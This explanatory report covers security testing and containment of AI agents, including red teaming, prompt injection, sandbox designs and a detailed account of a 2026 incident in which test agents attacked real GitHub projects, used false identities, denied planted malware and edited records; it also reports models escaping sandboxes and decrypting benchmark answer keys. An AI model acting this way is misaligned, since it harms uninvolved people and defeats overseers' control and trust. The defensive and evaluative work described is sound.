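# Security testing and containment of AI systems: methods, standards and the testing market

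## Security testing and containment: the basic ideas

Security testing of an AI system usually means attacking it, with the owner's permission, to learn how it can fail. The term also covers tests in which the AI system attacks practice computers that the tester has set up. Containment is the engineering that limits what the AI can reach, during such tests or in everyday use. AI developers, government institutes and hired security firms do this work, much of it with methods that ordinary computer security has used for decades. The subject became urgent in July 2026, when models in an internal OpenAI evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises the incident.

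### Model, agent and harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or run a program. An agent is a model that is connected to tools and takes many steps towards a goal.

Suppose a website's login page accepts blank passwords, and a developer tells an agent to fix the bug. The agent has two tools: a shell, which runs typed commands on a computer, and a package installer, which downloads ready-made code from the internet. The model writes a command that lists the project's files. Software around the model runs the command and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then writes commands to open the file that handles logins, edit it and run the project's tests. One test fails because a library is missing, so the model calls the installer and runs the tests again. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the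 software stops it.

That surrounding software is called the harness. It gives the model its tools, instructions and memory, and records what the model does. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes the agent harness (also called a scaffold), which lets the model act, from the evaluation harness, which assigns test tasks and grades the results. Evaluating an agent therefore means evaluating the model and its harness together. A buyer learns rather little about the bug-fixing agent from a test of the bare model, because most of the damage could happen through the shell and the installer.

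Anthropic's guide uses much the same login bug as a sample task. Automatic checks confirm that the repaired page rejects an empty password, and other graders assess the quality of the code and which tools the agent used. The guide also distinguishes the transcript, the full record of one attempt, from the outcome, the state of the system afterwards. An agent can write that it has fixed the login page while the page still accepts a blank password, so a tester needs to check both.

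### Red teaming, capability evaluation and containment

Three activities go by the name of AI security testing, and a contract that confuses them will buy the wrong work.

Red teaming is attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A red team might test the bug-fixing agent by planting instructions in a package's documentation and seeing whether the agent follows them. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines AI red teaming somewhat more broadly, as structured testing for flaws, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of the work of Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that a red team can look for new harms, whereas benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined.

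In security, a capability evaluation measures how well an AI agent can attack other systems. The agent attacks a practice system so that testers can learn what a criminal using it, or the agent acting by itself, could do to real computers. An agent that behaves exactly as its operator wishes can still get a worrying score. As CSIS notes, a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance when it obediently helps a malicious user.

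Containment limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts it with supervision, in which a person approves the agent's actions one by one. Supervision becomes less effective over time, and users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw. Training the model to behave well has limits too. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included, among routine setup steps, an instruction to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, the defences built around the model had nothing abnormal to detect. The company concluded that blocking the outgoing connection and access to the credentials would have prevented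 the leak.

The field's terminology does not separate these activities very well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* uses "expert red teaming" for sessions that probe both a model's capabilities and its safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to limit misuse. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the same institute's work, calls "red teaming" an overloaded term and prefers "task-based probing" for working with a model on a hard hacking problem. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, puts red-team testing and agent evaluations in separate categories, and lists sandbox configuration among the extra problems that agents bring. A buyer can learn more about a test by asking who or what will carry out the attack, and on which system, than by relying on the label.

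Capability evaluation depends on containment because the tester instructs an agent to break into computers and gives it the tools to do so. To find the upper limit of the agent's ability, the tester may also have to bypass its safeguards, as the AI Security Institute says of its own work. The agent's refusals then no longer protect anyone, and only the test environment separates the agent from the outside world. An agent skilled enough to be worth measuring may also be able to find a flaw in that environment.

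Containment also protects the accuracy of the test. Ghanem observes that players of public hacking competitions post their solutions online, so an agent with open internet access could look up an answer it was supposed to work out.

### Terms for attacks and exercises

Prompt injection places instructions in text that an AI system reads, to make the system act against its user or owner. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat the line as an order. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls something the system reads and does not need to use the system directly.

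A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round the developer's restrictions on a model's output, for example to obtain help that the model would normally refuse. In the CV case, by contrast, the victim is the recruiter, who has done nothing wrong.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a target system. Evaluators like the format because a program can score it by checking whether the submitted text matches the flag. But Ghanem notes that the score does not show how far a failed attempt got, and that the typical exercise runs on a few Linux machines that can all reach one another, with no defenders watching.

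A cyber range is a larger simulated network for practising attack and defence. NIST's *Cyber Ranges* describes them as safe and legal environments for training and for testing products. The ranges Ghanem describes have several operating systems, firewalls between machines and monitoring tools that the agent may set off. They can also score effects other than finding a flag, such as whether the agent interfered with simulated industrial equipment.

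### Terms for isolation

A sandbox is the isolated environment in which an agent's code runs. One definition collected in NIST's *Sandbox* adds the essential condition that the software inside can use only the system resources it is authorised to use. A sandbox escape happens when an agent breaks through a boundary that was in force. If the agent only uses a route that somebody left open, the problem is a configuration error and needs a different fix.

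Containers and virtual machines, two common types of sandbox, differ in what they share with the host computer. A container is an isolated set of processes that uses the host's own kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by software called a hypervisor. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine. With an ordinary container, a flaw in the shared kernel may be enough to expose the host. An agent that takes over a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

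Egress control limits which outside systems a sandbox may contact, and an allowlist names the permitted ones. For the bug-fixing agent, the allowlist might contain only the server from which the installer downloads packages.

### Standards, tests, audits and certificates

Sellers of testing services use these words loosely. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the subject, defines most of them precisely. The table applies those definitions to the bug-fixing agent.

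| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A document that states requirements | "The agent's code must have no access to customer records" |
| Test | Determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure | A laboratory plants 500 malicious instructions and counts how many the agent obeys |
| Audit | Gathering information and judging objectively how far the object meets the requirements | An auditor compares the vendor's access rules and logs with the standard |
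| Certification | A third party's statement that a product, person or organisation meets the requirements | A certifier states that the agent meets the standard |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that a tester or certifier is competent and impartial | A recognised body states that the laboratory can run such tests |

A test result, such as 12 instructions obeyed out of 500, is a pass or a fail only when somebody compares it with a stated requirement.

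Who does the assessment also matters. A third-party assessor is independent of the product's provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. A vendor's statement about its own product is a declaration, not a certificate, and even a certificate does not by itself carry a legal guarantee. Before it took its present name in February 2025, the AI Security Institute thought the science of evaluation was too young for independent tests to certify an AI system as safe.

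### What carries over from penetration testing

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system and report the flaws. AI testing borrows a good deal from this practice, and arguably should borrow more. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of penetration testing and should adopt its rules of engagement, which fix the scope, the forbidden actions and the testers' legal protection before work begins. The paper also recommends adopting threat modelling, which means deciding which attacker to imitate and with what resources, as well as shared tools and agreed procedures for disclosing flaws.

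A review covered 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on traditional red teaming. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, where the parties would agree on rules for the test, and none of the traditional papers reported an attack on an AI component. Weak disclosure has allowed a known flaw to reappear in another company's models. After researchers reported a flaw that let outsiders extract training data, OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

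Some specialists object that AI is fundamentally different from other software, and that applying cybersecurity practices to it will impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. They want separate disclosure centres and bug-bounty schemes for AI. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route, whether the weakness is in the AI or in the software around it. This answer is convincing for agents, whose shell, credentials and network connection are all conventional software. It also fits Microsoft's experience, where Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques aimed at the whole system often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks on the model, or better. The objection has more force for the model itself, because several assumptions behind penetration testing fail there.

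A single attempt to attack a model proves little, because the model's output may differ each time it gets the same input. Conventional exploits can also fail by chance. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *k* tries, which Anthropic calls pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that every try succeeds, which it calls pass^k, is *p*^*k*. An attack that works one time in a hundred has about a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. An attacker usually needs only one success, so the single-attempt rate understates the risk. Anthropic reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts, and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts.

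Natural language has no fixed grammar that a program could use to separate instructions from information. Prompt injection is usually compared to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. NIST finds a similar flaw in both, because instructions and data arrive through the same channel. David C accepts the comparison but warns that the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models. A database can take the command and the user's text separately, so that it never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. An attacker can also rephrase a malicious instruction in endless ways, so a filter for known phrases will miss some. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to limit the damage that a deceived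 model can do. Conventional security also has a few unfixable flaws, such as the Spectre weaknesses in processors, but Sinha and colleagues treat these as exceptions, whereas many of the best-known flaws in AI systems have no known fix.

Models also change often, so test results go out of date. The AI Security Institute suggests testing again after a significant model update, when the developer adds a tool such as web search, or when outsiders discover a new way around safeguards. In the last case, a result can become outdated even though the product has not changed. Improving a model can also make it more vulnerable. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be immune to instructions in an encoding it cannot read, while a larger model reads and follows them.

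The last difference has no real counterpart in older practice, because a web server does not look for weaknesses in the laboratory where it is being tested. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. Sinha and colleagues anticipated the problem and compared it to the threat from a dishonest employee. They judged in 2025 that such systems appeared to pose very little risk, but by the end of the following summer that judgement no longer held. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advises evaluators to read transcripts for signs of cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the instructions. The rules need stating because, if the project's history already contains a working repair, a developer would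 want the bug-fixing agent to find and use it, while an examiner might call that cheating.

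## Deciding what to test and what the agent may touch

The organisers of a test need two documents before it begins. A threat model sets out who or what might cause harm, by which route and with what resources, so that the organisers know what to look for. A scope states which systems and actions the test permits, and is meant to keep the test from hurting anyone.

### Writing the threat model

Anthropic sorts the risks of its agents by source, and each source calls for a different test. User misuse occurs when a person, through malice or carelessness, tells the agent to do something harmful, such as run a destructive command that the person does not understand. Model misbehaviour occurs when the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for. External attackers reach the agent through its tools, files or network connection, using prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software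 around the model.

| Source | What might happen | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| User misuse | A developer asks the agent to build a secret way past the login page | Make harmful requests, with the product's safeguards on |
| Model misbehaviour | The agent lacks permission to install a library, so it takes an administrator's password from a file | Give it ordinary tasks with obstacles, and look for actions nobody requested |
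| External attackers | A package's documentation tells the agent to send out customer records | Plant such instructions and count how often the agent obeys |

Model misbehaviour is easy to leave out of a test plan because there is no attacker to imitate. *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI developers, describes agents that received no security-related instructions, only common prompt lines such as "this task is urgent". After running into "access denied" errors, they attacked the systems that had blocked them. Better models do not necessarily reduce this risk. Anthropic finds that weaker models make more obvious mistakes, while stronger ones are better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

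For each source, the threat model should also list what the agent can reach and what it could damage. This list often suggests one defence against all three sources. If the administrator's password never enters the sandbox, it can't be stolen from there, whether the threat comes from a user, an attacker or the agent itself.

### Safeguards and internet access

Safeguards can hide what a model can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators who test only the public version of a model cannot reliably find the upper limit of its abilities. But testing with safeguards on measures the product that people can buy, and it keeps one more barrier in place if the agent misbehaves. A tester who needs both measurements can run both configurations and report the results separately.

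"Safeguards off" can mean several things, so the scope should specify which safeguards are off. A tester may switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. The agent may still have all of its training to refuse harmful requests. The developer may instead supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, without that training.

The argument for giving an agent internet access is that real attackers use it to download tools and look things up. Without a connection, the agent may fail for reasons that would not stop a criminal. Irregular made this argument after its own tests went wrong, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. But access also makes everyone on the internet a possible target without their agreement.

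One option in between is to provide a local copy of the servers from which the agent would download its tools, although the agent then lacks anything the tester failed to foresee. A tester can go further and use a simulator to produce the replies that the agent's tools would have returned. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this when they investigated an incident of their own, so that nothing the models did reached the real internet. This method is good for finding out what an agent would attempt, but less suitable for finding out whether an attack would succeed, because the simulator determines the outcome.

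The two choices are best made together. A tester can switch safeguards off at fairly little risk to outsiders if the network is closed, but if the internet is open, the model's training becomes outsiders' main protection.

### Targets, running time and instructions

A realistic target gives a better idea of what an agent could do to a real company. It also makes the model less likely to recognise the test and behave unusually well. Charnock and colleagues mention that the evaluator Apollo Research worried that Claude Sonnet 4.5's deception rates may have been low because the model recognised it was being tested.

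An invented detail in a test can cause real harm when it matches something real. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model broke into a real website during one of Irregular's tests, because the fictional target had the same name as a real domain and the network was open by mistake. Using names that end in .test or .example would prevent this kind of collision, since internet standards reserve those endings and nobody can register them. Invented software packages are harder to make safe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test of a Claude model in which the instructions named a package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems ran it. Checking the name beforehand would have revealed no conflict, so to prevent this the testers would have had to register the name themselves or block the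 model from publishing.

A longer run shows what a patient attacker could achieve and cuts off fewer agents that were about to succeed, but it also gives an agent more time to try unintended routes. A sensible limit is the length of time someone is available to watch the run and stop it.

What an agent is told about its surroundings can change its behaviour a good deal. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt part of the Hugging Face incident offline. A single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. When the line listed a download server instead, none of 70 agents posted. A tester should therefore tell the agent only about the resources it may use.

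Giving an agent false information about its test environment is worse than giving it none. *AI Safety* (2026) describes tests in which the testers told Claude agents they were in a simulation without internet access, but the agents were connected to the internet by mistake. An agent told this has a reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation. Testers also cannot count on keeping an agent ignorant of its environment. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that an agent in one of the institute's sandboxes identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its operators was, despite countermeasures.

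Whether to list forbidden actions depends on the purpose of the test. A rule against deceiving people has little effect on a test of how well the agent can hack a network. But it would invalidate a test of whether the agent deceives people unprompted, so the tester has to leave it out and rely on containment alone to protect outsiders.

### How much access outside testers get

Outside testers depend on the developer for access to the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels and matched them to three standards in the Code.

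| Level | What testers can do with the model | Examples of what the developer tells them | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send inputs and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; switch classifiers off; use helpful-only versions | The system prompt; the safety measures in use; topics left out of the training data | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
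| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model further on their own data, and see the probability it gave each word | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also read and change the model's internal activity, and examine the classifiers directly | Full internal test reports; a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

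Deeper access makes some tests more efficient and others possible for the first time. With access to word probabilities, testers need fewer samples to estimate how often a model would give a certain answer. By training the model further, they can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results. They note that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

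The match with the Code is the authors' own interpretation, based on public information, and they warn that a developer could meet the "state of the art" and still fail to comply. Practice also fell well short of AL1, the lowest level, in at least one respect. AL1 requires that outside evaluators have 20 business days, but those evaluating Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines the risks to a developer of giving outsiders access to its models. The report was written for RUSI, a London defence think tank, with support from Google and contributions from 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to risks such as theft of the model, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work has ended. A "high" rating means that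 an attack would be much harder without that type of access, "medium" means that the access helps the attacker substantially, and "low" means that it contributes little.

Permission to change a model's internals gets the worst ratings overall, scoring high for manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, real-world misuse and lingering access. Permission to send questions and read answers scores high only for bypassing safeguards. A separate table lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk and assigns them to the developer or to both parties. To prevent lingering access, for example, the developer makes credentials expire automatically, and both parties agree an end date and go through a termination checklist. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them as evidence accumulates.

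A contract that mentions only "AL1" would be ambiguous, because the two papers assign different items to the levels. Charnock and colleagues include the model's reasoning and the system prompt in AL1, whereas Hurel and colleagues put the raw reasoning and system prompts in AL2. The parties should list the items they mean.

Neither scheme limits what the model can do to the outside world. Hurel and colleagues focus on what people might do with their access and largely set aside model misbehaviour. For network and tool access, they rate only the risks of bypassed safeguards and lingering access, and mark real-world misuse as not applicable. Yet a tester with the lowest access level can switch off a model's classifiers and connect it to the internet, as AISI did in July 2026.

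### The UK AI Security Institute incident

To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, of which 43 used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran in virtual machines isolated from the institute's other systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. They also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

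The prompt told the agents to break into three connected practice networks and retrieve a flag. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the permitted networks and listed several systems as out of scope. It contained no rules about how the agents could use the internet.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor guide to how often agents would take such actions again, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind.

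Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post quoting the institute's technical report, gives a 34.5-hour timeline of the worst episode. A Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project, then used a second invented identity to vouch for the code. It emailed the project's maintainers under false names and planted instructions for other people's coding agents. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and posted a fake independent review. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

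A maintainer refused the code. A suspicious outsider ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were more limited. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup did not work. OpenAI notes that the task required none of this.

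On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. An agent that had not used Tor might well have continued for longer.

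The agents used a connection that the institute had left open on purpose. None of them escaped from its sandbox, so a stronger virtual machine would have made no difference.

AISI gives several reasons for what happened. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not thought that models with alignment training needed explicit prohibitions. Some prompts also contained errors that made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

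Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. The security technologist Bruce Schneier is more sympathetic to the institute. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, he says the agents went beyond the assignment but broke no explicit prohibition. He adds that deception is a normal part of hacking, so it should not surprise anyone.

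The critics are right about the attacks, since AISI had asked for hacking and left a route to real systems. The cover-up is harder to blame on a missing rule, because the agent kept deceiving people after one of them had identified the malware. How much this reveals about the model depends on whether it understood that the people were real. The technical report describes one point where a model seemed to recognise that it was dealing with the real GitHub, but AISI calls the overall evidence mixed. AISI also says that it saw few such events, under very specific conditions, and cannot say how likely they are elsewhere.

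The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for a test, whereas its cyber ranges used to have it by default. It is adding finer network controls to the ranges, as well as monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run. It will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

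### A model scope statement

The institute's prompt listed its targets but didn't mention the internet, the people on it or the other agents. The following statement would have covered them, and could go into both the agent's prompt and the agreement with the model's developer.

> 1. Attack only the three practice networks on the attached list. Every other system is out of scope, even if it seems related to the task.
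> 2. Use the internet only to download published tools. Do not create accounts, post or upload anything, or scan or attack any outside system.
> 3. The people you could reach over the internet are real and have not agreed to take part. Do not contact, impersonate or deceive them.
> 4. Do not use accounts, credentials or messages that you find outside the practice networks, and do not leave any for other agents.
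> 5. If you are unsure whether an action is allowed, do not take it. If you find no permitted solution, stop and report that.
> 6. The run ends after eight hours. The test lead may stop it earlier.

The agreement should also record which safeguards are off, why the test needs internet access, who is monitoring it and whom to call if something goes wrong.

The statement commits the people who sign it, but the agent receives it only as more text in the prompt. Anthropic points out that prompts and training affect what a model tends to do, not what it is able to do. An agent can also misapply a rule it is trying to follow. The Mythos 5 agent seems to have mistaken the GitHub project for part of the exercise, so rule 1 would have helped only if the agent had checked the project against the list. Schneier thinks a better prompt might have avoided the deception here, but that no wording will work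 in every case because so much depends on context that models do not grasp.

Technical controls can back up some of the rules. A network filter can enforce much of rule 2 by allowing connections only to a download server, and a timer can enforce rule 6. No filter will recognise every deceptive message, so the reliable way to enforce rule 3 is to give the agent no route to people outside the test. Rule 5 depends on the agent's judgement. A scope cannot grant permission on behalf of someone who never signed it, such as the maintainer of a public software project.

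## Choosing how to isolate the agent's code

A scope statement sets out what an agent is allowed to access, and a sandbox places technical limits on its code. Choosing a sandbox means deciding how much of the host computer to expose to that code and how much speed and convenience to give up for better protection.

The methods differ mainly in how they handle system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over the network. When the bug-fixing agent runs its project's tests, the tests may make thousands of these requests. If the host's kernel handles them, a flaw in that kernel may let the agent's code take over the host. Stronger methods put other software or hardware between the agent's code and the host's kernel.

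Some harnesses only compare each command with a list of forbidden ones before running it, which is a poor substitute for isolation. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that once a command has started another program, the harness can no longer see or control what happens. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a test of 1,709 such lists from public projects. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

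### Methods that share the host's kernel

An operating-system permission sandbox runs the agent's code as an ordinary process, but the kernel refuses requests that break the sandbox's rules. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux work this way. The rules might let the bug-fixing agent read the system's libraries and write only inside the project folder, but block all network connections. They also apply to every program that the agent's commands start.

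The code still shares the host's kernel and any files that the rules allow. The boundary fails if the kernel has an exploitable flaw or a rule allows too much. But the method is very fast. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox built from Landlock and a system-call filter. The sandbox added about 5 milliseconds to the time to run a trivial command, and a database ran inside it at full speed.

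Most of the upkeep is work on the rules, since each build tool, for example, needs access to its own temporary folders. Rules loose enough for every program leave most of the kernel exposed. Wang and Zheng do not claim to protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM when hostile code from several customers runs on one machine.

A container also uses the host's kernel, but gives the code a more complete environment of its own. Linux builds containers from several features:

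- Namespaces give the processes their own view of things such as user accounts, running programs and network interfaces.
- Control groups limit how much memory and processor time they can use.
- System-call filters reject chosen requests to the kernel.

*Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the filter as the most important security boundary of these. It is also the hardest to set, because a strict filter breaks programs and a loose one leaves more of the kernel open to attack. A trivial program needed 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needed 224.

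*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that one kernel flaw is enough for code to leave a container. The software that starts the container can fail too. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in runc, a widely used program of this type, which let a specially made container reach the host's files. Containers also start more slowly than permission sandboxes. In Wang and Zheng's test, the popular container system Docker took roughly a quarter of a second. But containers run most Linux software unchanged, and a single server can hold thousands of them.

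### Methods that give the code its own kernel

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, is a program that imitates a Linux kernel. It answers the agent's system calls itself and makes only a restricted set of requests to the real kernel. If the agent's code asks for its own process number, for instance, gVisor looks the number up in its own table, and the question never reaches the host. To break out, according to the gVisor project, an attacker would have to exploit both the imitation kernel and the real one, which share no code. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to an ordinary container but considers its protection potentially weaker than a virtual machine's.

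A program running in gVisor can't use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not rewritten. How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower. Neither delay mattered much there because the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. An agent that compiles a large project reads far more files and would probably slow down noticeably.

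An agent's code can get out of a full virtual machine only if the hypervisor fails. On Linux the hypervisor usually consists of KVM, which runs inside the host's kernel, and a program such as QEMU, which simulates the disk, network card and other devices. In 2020 QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw.

Full virtual machines typically take seconds to start, use the most memory and add a second operating system that staff must keep up to date. But they are the most compatible option and the practical choice for an agent that must work with Windows, Android or graphical programs.

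Escapes by capable agents have damaged the reputation of virtual machines, which the gVisor project calls the "gold standard" of isolation. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from a standard virtual machine three times, the last time after the tester had rebuilt QEMU from its newest source code. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the firm's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine offers too much to attack, and that even a simulated display gives an agent more to attack. A trial on one developer's machine can't be used to estimate an escape rate, but it shows that a fully updated virtual machine may not contain an agent.

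A microVM reduces the amount of code that can fail. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with a program of about 50,000 lines that simulates only a few essential devices and leaves out others, such as a display. Agache and colleagues report that a Firecracker microVM adds less than 5 MB of memory and starts running an application in under 125 milliseconds. Its compatibility is limited, however, since Firecracker cannot run Windows without major changes. A microVM is also only somewhat safer than a full virtual machine, because a flaw in KVM could break the isolation of both.

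Published comparisons of starting times conflict. Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor, though they did not measure either. Measurements in *Nanvix* (2026), a paper on a new operating system, imply that gVisor starts faster when Firecracker has to boot Linux from scratch. Buyers who care about the difference are better off timing both on the intended workload.

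At scale, memory may matter more than startup time. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One server has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. DeepSeek uses containers for most programming tasks and microVMs for security work. It runs the containers inside virtual machines, so code that escapes from a container must still get past a hypervisor.

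### Separate hardware

The strongest option is to give the agent a computer of its own. Its code then shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with anything valuable. This also rules out side-channel attacks, in which code infers another program's secrets from the behaviour of a shared processor. gVisor does not prevent these attacks. To do damage elsewhere, the agent would have to get through the network or the systems that control the test. The drawbacks are that the machine may sit idle between runs and that staff have to wipe it thoroughly before reuse. Some cloud providers rent whole machines to customers who want this separation.

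*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that runs on one computer, with the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another. The supervisor enforces the file and network rules and keeps the log. Protection built into the processor separates the two virtual machines from each other and from the host, so an agent that takes over its own virtual machine or the host's operating system still can't change the rules. The boundary can fail only if there is a flaw in the supervisor, the processor or the processor's built-in software.

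Airlock slowed file access and short network messages by less than 15%, but cut network bandwidth by half or more. Buyers can't order it yet. It ran on a small development board with modified Arm software, and versions for Intel and AMD processors would need those companies' cooperation.

### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it isolates three of its products. It chose a different method for each, depending on where the code runs and how well the user can judge what the agent is doing.

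The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, never on the user's computer. The container's files last for one session. Anthropic still has the familiar problem of protecting its own systems and isolating customers from one another. The arrangement also limits what Claude can do, because Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files.

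Claude Code runs on a developer's machine, among the developer's files. At first it could read freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Within weeks Anthropic saw approval fatigue, with people paying less attention to each request as the number of requests grew. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is probably harmless, so the approval rate of about 93% mentioned earlier doesn't prove carelessness by itself. But someone who approves almost every request can easily approve a harmful one.

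Anthropic then added a permission sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and a similar tool, bubblewrap, on Linux. The agent can read files and can write inside the project folder, but has no network access by default. Because the operating system now blocks many dangerous actions, Claude Code shows 84% fewer permission prompts. This reduction doesn't directly measure how many attacks the sandbox stops.

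Two weaknesses remain. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive malicious prompt or a tired user's approval can still let a command run without protection. The agent can also read many files outside the project folder. NVIDIA recommends blocking this access because developers often keep passwords and keys in those files.

NVIDIA also wants users to approve each exception every time, since an attacker could exploit a saved approval, but this could worsen approval fatigue. To leave users with few decisions, NVIDIA would let the agent do routine work without asking and block the most dangerous actions even if the user approves them. Anthropic has since automated some approvals with a classifier, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. Anthropic treats the classifier as an extra layer, not as a replacement for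 the sandbox.

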